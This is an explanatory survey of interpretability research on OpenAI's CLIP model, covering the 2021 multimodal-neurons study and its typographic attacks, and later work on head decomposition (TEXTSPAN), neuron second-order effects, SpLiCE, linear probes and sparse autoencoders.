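# Interpretability research on CLIP after the 2021 multimodal-neurons study

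## What CLIP is and what the 2021 neuron study showed

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a piece of text fits a picture. OpenAI announced it in January 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space called the joint embedding space. The vectors for a photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" should point in similar directions. Developers use these vectors to classify images, outline objects and steer image generators. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that researchers still have only a limited understanding of what the vectors encode.

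Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts inside a trained network do. CLIP is an appealing subject because it places words and images in the same space, so researchers might be able to describe parts of its image encoder in plain language. Most of the work since 2021 bears on how accurate these descriptions are.

### Training and zero-shot classification

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on a private collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They built eight image encoders, of which five were ResNets, an older design that slides small learned filters across the picture, and three were vision transformers.

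Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is the dot product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$, which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The contrastive objective is to make this loss small:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

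The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. The model learns the temperature $\tau$ along with its other parameters. A smaller $\tau$ makes the probabilities more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities:

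| | "a dog on a beach" | "a slice of pizza" | "a lighthouse at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| pizza photo | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| lighthouse photo | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the dog photo's row gives exponentials of about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the right caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 67%. The right caption gets 91% for the pizza photo but only 59% for the lighthouse photo, which is nearly as similar to the beach caption as to its own. The loss, averaged over rows and columns, is 0.34. It would be 1.10 if all three captions were given equal probability. A training step adjusts both encoders to raise the three diagonal similarities relative to the other six. OpenAI's actual batches held about 32,000 pairs.

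The loss rewards CLIP for encoding whatever helps tell one caption from 32,000 others, whether that is an object, a city, a celebrity, a drawing style or a word on a sign.

After training, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to sort, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. OpenAI's January announcement, *CLIP*, presented this as a way to get a classifier from category names alone. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy with this method on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand object categories. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best earlier zero-shot result was about 12%.

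### Inside the vision transformer

Most of the later research concerns CLIP's vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (14 pixels wide in ViT-L/14) and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final state becomes the image representation.

Each layer then does two things. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, and each one computes how much weight every token should get and moves a weighted mix of their contents into the class token (the patches receive such mixes too). In the MLP step, named after the multilayer perceptron, a small network processes each token on its own; its hidden units are the MLP neurons. Neither step overwrites what was there. With $Z^{l}$ for all the tokens after layer $l$, Gandelsman and colleagues write the two steps as

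$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so the final class token equals its starting value plus one term from each attention step and one from each MLP step. Each attention term is itself a sum over heads. A last matrix projects the total into the joint embedding space. Leaving aside a normalisation step, it can also project each term separately, so researchers can compare a single head's output with text. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which presents a method for reading CLIP's weights, still starts from this sum.

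### The 2021 article

The study that started the field dealt with the ResNets and involved none of this machinery. Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in the online journal Distill on March 4, 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. Gabriel Goh led the research, and Radford was a co-author. According to the contribution notes, Radford developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and advised Goh every week. When the team found that the model was using written text to classify images, Radford proposed attacks with written words as a research direction.

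To examine neurons, the team generated images that made a neuron fire strongly, collected dataset images that did the same, and fed in pictures of English words. Many neurons responded to one person or idea in whatever form it appeared. The best-known example fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it to a human neuron that, in a 2005 study in *Nature*, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Other neurons responded to regions, emotions, holidays or art styles, and some linked ideas in ugly ways; an immigration neuron, for example, responded to Latin America. The team studied a Donald Trump neuron most closely, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that drove its activation more than 30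 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly.

If a neuron responds to an object's written name as well as to the object itself, putting that name on something else should be able to make CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one. To measure how often such typographic attacks work, the team then automatically pasted words onto ImageNet photographs, eight copies to a picture. The most successful attacks produced the intended classification 97% of the time while altering about 7% of the pixels.

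The 2021 study left most of CLIP unexamined. Its survey of neurons covered only the final convolutional layer of four ResNet models, leaving out the earlier layers, the text encoder and all three vision transformers. The team had trouble getting its image-generation technique to work at all on the largest models and did not know why. Researchers were slow to give transformers the same attention. As late as October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* described the mechanistic study of them as "still emerging".

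The neuron-by-neuron approach missed things even within the layer it studied. In a post accompanying the article, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in staff members' own photographs, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. The team looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the city didn't break down neatly into units like "California" and "city". A catalogue of labelled neurons would therefore leave out something the model clearly represents, and nobody knew how many other such gaps there were.

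The evidence for the neuron labels was limited. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from a layer that has about 2,560 in the main model. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic (responding to several unrelated concepts) and 6% not yet interpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64% to 88%. That figure also reflects the researchers' own judgment, and the share of labels that would survive a test could differ. They studied only a few neurons as closely as the Trump neuron. Even for those, according to the article's appendix, the plots show precision but not recall. They show what a neuron is responding to when it fires strongly, but can easily miss pictures of the concept that don't make it fire.

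### OpenAI's weights and OpenCLIP

OpenAI released the weights of two of the ResNets, RN50x4 and RN101, alongside the Distill article, but it kept the training data private, which made it hard to check where any feature had come from. OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction, addressed this with models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. LAION-2B, the English subset that researchers use most, has 2.32 billion pairs.

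OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP are easy to confuse, but they perform differently on some tasks. Cherti and colleagues trained OpenCLIP with the same vision-transformer designs as OpenAI and largely the same recipe. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 75.2% on ImageNet, close to the 75.5% for OpenAI's, but it scored 71.1% against 61.1% on a standard test of finding the right image for a caption. As the models grew, OpenAI's improved faster at classification and OpenCLIP's at retrieval. Cherti and colleagues suspected that the training data caused this, because they found that batch size, the main other difference, changed results by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

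Much of the later interpretability work, including that of Gandelsman and colleagues, used OpenCLIP models. A component found in OpenAI's CLIP models may not exist in OpenCLIP models, or vice versa. Even among OpenAI's own ResNets, Goh and colleagues found an Australia neuron in every model they examined but a United Kingdom neuron in only some of them.

### Four tests of an interpretation

There are at least four ways to check a claim that some part of CLIP stands for "Christmas", and the claim can pass one check and fail another.

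A label should fit the inputs that activate the part of the network it describes. The CoSy benchmark is a common test of this fit. As *LINE* (2026), a paper on labelling neurons with language models, describes it, an image generator makes pictures of the proposed label, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control does. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead rescales the neuron's average response to the generated pictures, so that the candidate label that activates the neuron least scores 0 and the one that activates it most scores 1. Both measures can give a high score to a label that covers only one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to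 Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip; "Philadelphia" could score well because few control photographs would show the other two. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) criticizes the use of different scores in different papers, often without a theoretical reason for the choice.

Reconstruction is a stricter test of whether the described parts produce the model's behaviour. A researcher keeps those parts, neutralises the rest, and checks whether the behaviour remains. One way to neutralise a part is mean-ablation, which replaces its output with its average over many images. Goh and colleagues did something similar when they built an ImageNet classifier that used only three neurons per class on average. The right class was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is impressive for so few neurons, but far below the whole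 model's accuracy. The classifier that the team attacked with written words had got 74.2% of its images right on the first guess.

Another way to test a label is to change the part it describes and see whether the effect is what the label predicts. Goh and colleagues checked their account of how CLIP combines emotions by feeding in a blank image, raising one neuron's activation, and confirming that the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. Outside CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that altering multimodal neurons in a language model that receives images can remove a concept from the captions it writes. Checking that a neuron's activity matches its label cannot establish such effects, because a neuron may fire reliably for Christmas trees while the rest of the network makes no use of it.

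Finally, agreement means that the label has support from people with no stake in it, or from annotations that someone else made for another purpose. In the 2021 study, the labellers could not see how strongly an image had activated the neuron, which is a real safeguard. But co-author Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 of the images, and the labellers chose their categories with the team's hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

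## Splitting CLIP's image representation into parts described in words

Goh and colleagues looked for what made single neurons fire. Gandelsman and colleagues instead started from the final image vector and worked out how much each part of the network had added to it. They studied three OpenCLIP vision transformers trained on LAION-2B: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14.

### The image vector as a sum

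Written out in full, the residual-stream sum behind the vector $M(I)$ of an image $I$ is

$$M(I) = P\,[Z^{0}]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

The subscript picks out the class token, and $P$ is the final projection matrix. The attention terms split further. In layer $l$, head $h$ gives token $i$ a weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, multiplies the token's current vector $z_i^{l-1}$ by a fixed matrix $W^{l,h}$, and adds the result to the class token. The attention part of the sum therefore consists of pieces

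$$c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1},$$

one for each token, layer and head. Every piece is a vector in the joint embedding space, so its dot product with a sentence's vector measures how much it adds to the match between image and sentence. Adding the pieces over all tokens gives one head's contribution, and adding them over all layers and heads gives one patch's contribution. The final normalisation step rescales the total by an amount that differs from image to image. Gandelsman and colleagues computed this amount for each image and folded it into $P$.

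The sum includes only direct effects, meaning what each component adds to the output without passing through later layers. An early layer could have almost no direct effect and still be essential because it prepares the patches for later heads.

To find out which direct effects matter, the team replaced the direct contributions of different layers with their averages (mean-ablation) and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing those of all the MLP layers at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L, from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H and from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B. Replacing those of all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. Accuracy collapsed only when the team replaced the last four as well, so the rest of the analysis covers only those four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L.

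The split by patches shows which parts of a picture match a sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues turned the patch scores into outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs and compared them with existing annotations. The outlines were correct for 75.2% of pixels, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tried. This is good evidence that the patch scores locate the right parts of a picture, because the annotations were made independently of the theory.

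### Labelling heads with TEXTSPAN

To describe a head in words, the team wrote an algorithm, TEXTSPAN, that picks sentences from a large pool. It first projects every sentence's vector onto the space that the head's outputs occupy, and then works as follows:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Take the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
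3. Subtract from all the contributions, and from all the remaining sentences, whatever lies along the chosen sentence's direction.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough sentences.

The aim is to explain as much of the variance in the head's output as possible. Suppose a head writes in only two dimensions and its outputs for four images, after subtracting the average, are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The pool has three texts:

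| Text | Vector | Dot products | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 9 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| "red ball" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3, −1.8, 1.8, −3 | 6.12 |

TEXTSPAN picks "red" first. Subtracting the horizontal part leaves outputs of (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and reduces "red ball" to (0, 0.6). The variances are now 1 for "round" and 0.36 for "red ball", so TEXTSPAN picks "round" second. Both labels are right, and together they explain all 10 units of variance.

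Without "round" in the pool, TEXTSPAN still picks "red" first, but then picks "red ball", whose remaining part (0, 0.6) points in the same direction as "round". The second direction is therefore labeled "red ball" even though it encodes only roundness. The two labels still explain all 10 units of variance, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

The contents of the pool therefore matter a lot. Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write general image descriptions, looked at the first results, and then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This brought the pool to 3,498 sentences and gave the categories they had already noticed more chances to appear in the results.

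Some heads have top descriptions that share a clear theme. The top five for one head in ViT-L are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Another head's are all photographs taken in particular places, such as Arizona and Seoul, and a third head's are all single letters. When the team looked up the images that best matched a head's top description, the images usually showed what it described. To weaken typographic attacks, later researchers have switched off heads that carry written words.

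The team also tested reconstruction by replacing the output of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and everything else with averages. The model kept 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.25% for the intact model. They present this as reducing a 768-dimensional output to 60 dimensions, but that overstates the reduction. According to *From Weights to Concepts*, the matrix $W^{l,h}$ of each head in this model has rank 64, so each head's output can vary in only about 64 independent directions. Sixty texts will nearly span that space whatever they mean. It is more informative that ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

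Many heads have no clear role. The top descriptions for one of them are dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may make sense only when considered together.

Later papers measured how many attention heads have descriptions that fit a common label. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) required at least three of a head's top five descriptions to fit. Of the heads studied, 56% met this criterion in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, but only 15% did in its ViT-B/32. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) introduced a stricter measure, the concept consistency score, which counts how many of the five descriptions three language models unanimously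 match to the label. Only 16.7% to 32.8% of late heads scored five out of five, depending on the CLIP model. Switching off those heads usually reduced accuracy more than switching off low-scoring ones, but on the ten-category benchmark CIFAR-10, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 lost more accuracy when the low-scoring heads were switched off.

### Removing the background

If a head represents places, removing it should make CLIP rely less on them. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. A model that relies on the background will mistake a land bird in front of a lake for a water bird. The usual measure is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately.

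The team read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to deal with locations, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
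| Location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

People usually cite the 25-point gain on ViT-L. One of the random ablations gained 10 points without using any labels, so the labels can't account for the whole improvement. But that was the best of five random tries, which makes it a demanding baseline, and it still fell 15 points short of ablating the chosen heads.

ViT-H gained only about six points, and its results on other groups of images help explain why. Removing the location heads raised its accuracy on land birds in front of water from 71.0% to 87.9%, but lowered its accuracy on water birds in front of water from 69.8% to 62.3%. The ablation weakened the background cue, but it couldn't fix ViT-H's difficulty recognising water birds, which was present even when they appeared in their usual surroundings.

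Ablating a whole head is also crude, because a head that handles places may do other things too. *From Weights to Concepts* applies singular value decomposition to each head's matrix, which splits it into ranked pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to. An algorithm then describes each written direction as a mix of a few phrases, without running any images through the model. Switching off only the background-related directions raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% in a rerun that removed whole heads. Switching off the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1% on average. This method and TEXTSPAN give similar descriptions of at least one head. TEXTSPAN describes it with scenes of winter, spring, autumn and summer, and the phrases for its strongest direction include "late december" and "winterwear".

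### Following neurons through later heads

The MLP neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, but much of the input to the late heads could come from neurons in earlier layers. Deleting a neuron reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore traced only the path from a neuron into the residual stream, through the heads of all later layers, and then directly to the output.

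Suppose neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ on token $i$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the token. Its second-order effect on the image vector is

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\right)\left(P\,W^{l',h} w^{l,n}\right)$$

The first bracket depends on the image and is large when the neuron fires on a patch that a later head attends to. The second depends only on the weights and gives the direction in which that head passes on the neuron's signal.

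In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, these effects matter most in layers 8 to 10, just before and among the heads with the largest direct effects. Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and replacing its effect on the other images with an average did little harm to accuracy. Each neuron's effect also lies roughly along a single direction in the joint embedding space. Replacing the effects with multiples of that direction barely changed accuracy, although in layer 9 it accounted for only 48% of the variance. Much of the variation in these vectors therefore seems not to affect which class ranks first.

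A single direction is convenient because it can be written as a weighted sum of text vectors. The texts in these sums show that many neurons are polysemantic. One neuron's texts include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the largest effect show both boats and cars. However, the model came close to its original accuracy only with 128 texts per neuron, which is too many for a readable explanation.

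To check that these odd combinations affect CLIP's behaviour, the team used them to create misleading images. For the pair "dog" and "deer", they found the neurons that contributed most to distinguishing them and collected words from those neurons' lists that pushed the classification towards "deer". A language model wrote scenes that combined some of these words with a dog but no deer, and an image generator drew them. If the neurons really do mix up the concepts, the extra objects should make CLIP classify the image as a deer.

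This worked for an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures. For the other four pairs of classes, the method fooled CLIP with between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures out of 100. Words from randomly chosen neurons fooled it with at most 1.3. A tougher comparison, which ignored neurons and used the words whose vectors were closest to the difference between the two classes, fooled it with up to 5.0. For birds misclassified as frogs, the neuron method's lead of 8.0 to 5.0 is smaller than the spread between its own runs. The experiment confirms that some of the overlaps are real and can cause misclassifications, but CLIP still classified more than three-quarters of the pictures correctly in every task.

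The 2024 study gives some reasons for the low rates. The image generator may leave out crucial objects. A neuron may also stay inactive when another one is active, and the analysis doesn't cover such interactions or the ways in which neurons change later heads' attention patterns.

None of this transfers directly to the ResNets in which Goh and colleagues found their neurons, because a ResNet applies a nonlinear function after each addition, so its layers no longer form a simple sum. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) avoids this problem by splitting only the last stage, into pairs of one final-layer neuron and one attention head. A single direction described each pair with no loss of accuracy, and averaging out the least important 80% of pairs lowered accuracy by only about five points. Many pairs were still polysemantic.

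### SpLiCE and the part that words leave out

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, described the encoder's final image vector as a short weighted list of words, without analyzing the encoder's internals. Their vocabulary was the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of a LAION dataset, after filtering out near-duplicates. Because they fixed the vocabulary beforehand, every direction comes with a name, unlike in a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own dictionary.

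The method assumes that an image contains only a few of all the possible concepts, and that CLIP encodes only those concepts, not other properties such as lighting or camera position. It also assumes that concepts combine linearly and that a concept has the same vector whether it comes from a picture or a text. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that any of these assumptions holds exactly.

They roughly checked linearity by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The best approximation of the combined image's vector was a nearly equal mix of the two pictures' separate vectors, with weights of about 0.48 and 0.45. But its cosine similarity to the real vector was only 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained.

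The assumption about matching vectors fails in unmodified CLIP. Image vectors occupy one narrow cone of the joint embedding space and text vectors occupy another, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. The average cosine similarity is around 0.3 between two random images or two random captions, but close to zero between a random image and a random caption. Therefore, no positive combination of text vectors could produce the image vectors. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average concept vector from each concept vector, then rescaling the results to length 1.

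Let $z$ be the corrected image vector and let the columns of $C$ be the 15,000 corrected concept vectors. SpLiCE looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total weight and pushes most weights to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of concepts. The main experiments, on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, used 5 to 20 concepts per image. The weights can't be negative because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

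The lists are easy to read and sometimes informative. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, the main concepts are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies they include "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs in the validation set contain purple flowers. For kimonos they include "doll", although all the pictures show real people, which suggests a bias in CLIP or in its training captions.

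Bhalla and colleagues also tested the labels by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. With a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the concept weights, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. So the two concepts carry most of the SpLiCE description's information about glasses. The experiment can't show the same for CLIP's original vector, because SpLiCE had already discarded part of it.

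The effect of deleting a concept also depends on the method. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that SpLiCE puts most of its weight on the first few concepts. In an example with two similar videos, deleting the top concept reduced their similarity sharply under SpLiCE, but much less under GRACE, a newer method that spreads the weight more evenly.

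SpLiCE discards a large part of CLIP's image representation. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, accuracy fell only from 67% to 66% on the scene benchmark SUN397, though it fell from 92% to 83% on the object benchmark VOC 2007. Yet the reconstructed vectors were often no closer to the originals than reconstructions from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the missing part is non-semantic "noise", which a word-based description should leave out and classification doesn't need. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the same explanation for its own imperfect reconstructions.

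Their results support this only in part. When they added ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary, accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly. Many of the classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't identify. So the missing part had contained the difference between similar species, which is clearly semantic. With 512 concepts per image, SpLiCE recovered CLIP's full accuracy, so the shorter lists had also left out something useful. But this recovery is weak evidence about the words themselves, because the vectors have only 512 dimensions and that many directions can rebuild almost any vector.

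SpLiCE's lists also suggest that CLIP encodes some information about lighting and camera position. They include "macro shot" for a close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a black-and-white photograph. Encoding such details helps CLIP match images to captions, because people mention them in captions.

Besides noise, poor reconstruction may also occur because a few directions can't cover a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which tests another decomposition against SpLiCE, found that reconstructions improved as the number of concepts grew. With the same number of concepts, reconstructions were worse for ViT-L/14, which has 768 dimensions, than for ViT-B/32, which has 512. Some of what SpLiCE discards may well be noise, but a good score on a classification benchmark can't establish how much. A better test would be to train classifiers on the discarded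 part alone and see which concepts they could still detect.

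## Testing CLIP for concepts with probes and sparse autoencoders

Descriptions like those from TEXTSPAN and SpLiCE can leave out things that CLIP's vectors encode. Trying to predict a concept from an image vector tests more directly whether the vector encodes it. Researchers either compare the image vector with the text vector of a phrase such as "striped wings", or train a linear probe on labelled pictures to separate those with striped wings from those without.

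A concept bottleneck model classifies images using only such concept scores. In the form given by Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, it computes

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(W_c\,a + b_c), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y\,\hat{c} + b_y)$$

Here $a$ is the image vector, each row of $W_c$ is the direction for one concept, and $\sigma$ maps each score to between 0 and 1. The final classifier uses only these scores, so a user can check which concepts led to the answer "woodpecker". The concept directions can come from labelled photographs, from a language model's phrases encoded with CLIP's text encoder, or from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

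The main objection is that high accuracy doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. A "webbed feet" score might respond to water, or to ducks in general, and still help the classifier identify ducks.

### Random words as a control

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this objection on a popular method that needs no training. In this method, GPT-3 writes several descriptions of each class, and the score for "waffle" is the image's average similarity to sentences like "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape." With CLIP's ViT-B/32, the descriptions raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 57.34% to 58.56%. When they replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of random characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", accuracy was 58.57%. With ViT-L/14, the random text reached 68.95% and GPT-3's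 descriptions reached 69.14%.

The likely explanation is that averaging over many sentences gives a steadier estimate of how CLIP represents the class name, whatever else the sentences contain. Using only the best-matching description for each class lowered accuracy on eleven benchmarks from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% that CLIP gets with no descriptions. This supports the explanation, because the best-matching description should work well if CLIP were matching the descriptions to the picture.

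The words do affect CLIP's accuracy, though. When the team gave each class the descriptions of some other class, accuracy on the eight benchmarks fell to 55.03%. Broad category words also helped where class names were vague. Adding "land use" to the prompts for satellite photographs, which have labels like "Industrial", raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%. But the meaning of the added word can't fully explain these gains, since "food" and "land use" both helped slightly more than "bird" on a benchmark of bird species.

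### Matching colours to objects

Probes have also helped to settle what information CLIP encodes about scenes with several objects. Earlier studies had found that CLIP often fails to distinguish a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle from one of a blue square and an orange triangle. They concluded that it treats a scene as a "bag of words", an unordered list of objects and properties. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reproduced the failure on three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 50% to 56% of the time (chance is 50%).

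The failure could mean that the image vector doesn't record which colour belongs to which object (the "binding"), or that it does but the comparison with the text vector doesn't use it. To find out which, the team trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The cube probe, for example, predicted the cube's colour from the vector of the whole scene. The team then tested the probes on object-colour combinations missing from the training data. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on image vectors and at least 99% on text vectors.

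Chance was 12% or 25%, depending on the dataset, but that baseline is too easy to beat, because a probe that detected only the scene's two colours could still get the cube's colour right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The image result is well above its control, but the text result is less impressive than it looks, because the control's 85% suggests that those encoders still held some information about which colour belonged to which object.

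A second experiment used a task from psychology. A classifier has to determine whether a scene with many green spheres and red cubes also contains one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same either way, so it can't give the answer. Classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while matching against captions stayed at chance. But accuracy at reading individual colours from the image vectors fell to around 60% in scenes with many objects.

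If both vectors hold the binding but encode it in different directions, a linear map might line them up. The team froze CLIP and trained a single matrix $A$, so that the score for an image and a caption became

$$s = f_{\text{image}}(I)^{\top} A\, f_{\text{text}}(t)$$

Training used captions with swapped properties as wrong answers. Accuracy on the three sets of scenes rose to between 94% and 97%. The gains on photographs were smaller. Accuracy in a test of matching properties to objects rose from 63% to 69%, though retraining all of CLIP on similar data raised it only to 71%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at ordinary single-object classification.

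The contrastive loss may explain the mismatch. A training batch rarely contains the same caption with its adjectives swapped, so the objects and attributes in an image are usually enough to identify its caption, without information about which attribute belongs to which object. Training therefore does little to make the two encoders represent this binding in the same way. As a result, concept scores based on text can miss information that the image vector contains.

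### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Both text scores and probes find only the concepts that someone thinks to test. An SAE learns its own dictionary from the activations. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, n_j$$

where each $n_j$ is a learned direction of length 1, called a feature, and $f_j(x)$ is the strength of that feature in $x$. An encoder computes the strengths as $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The dictionary usually has many times more features than $x$ has dimensions. To make the SAE use only a few at once, the standard training loss includes the same kind of penalty as SpLiCE:

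$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

The penalty has a side effect. Suppose $x - b$ is exactly one feature's direction, so the correct strength is 1. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the strength even when its dictionary is perfect. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths:

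$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))$$

A Top-K SAE keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, strengths of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2 become 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0. The user therefore sets the number of active features directly. Gao and colleagues found that Top-K SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. Goh and Radford, who had worked on the 2021 neuron study, co-wrote the paper.

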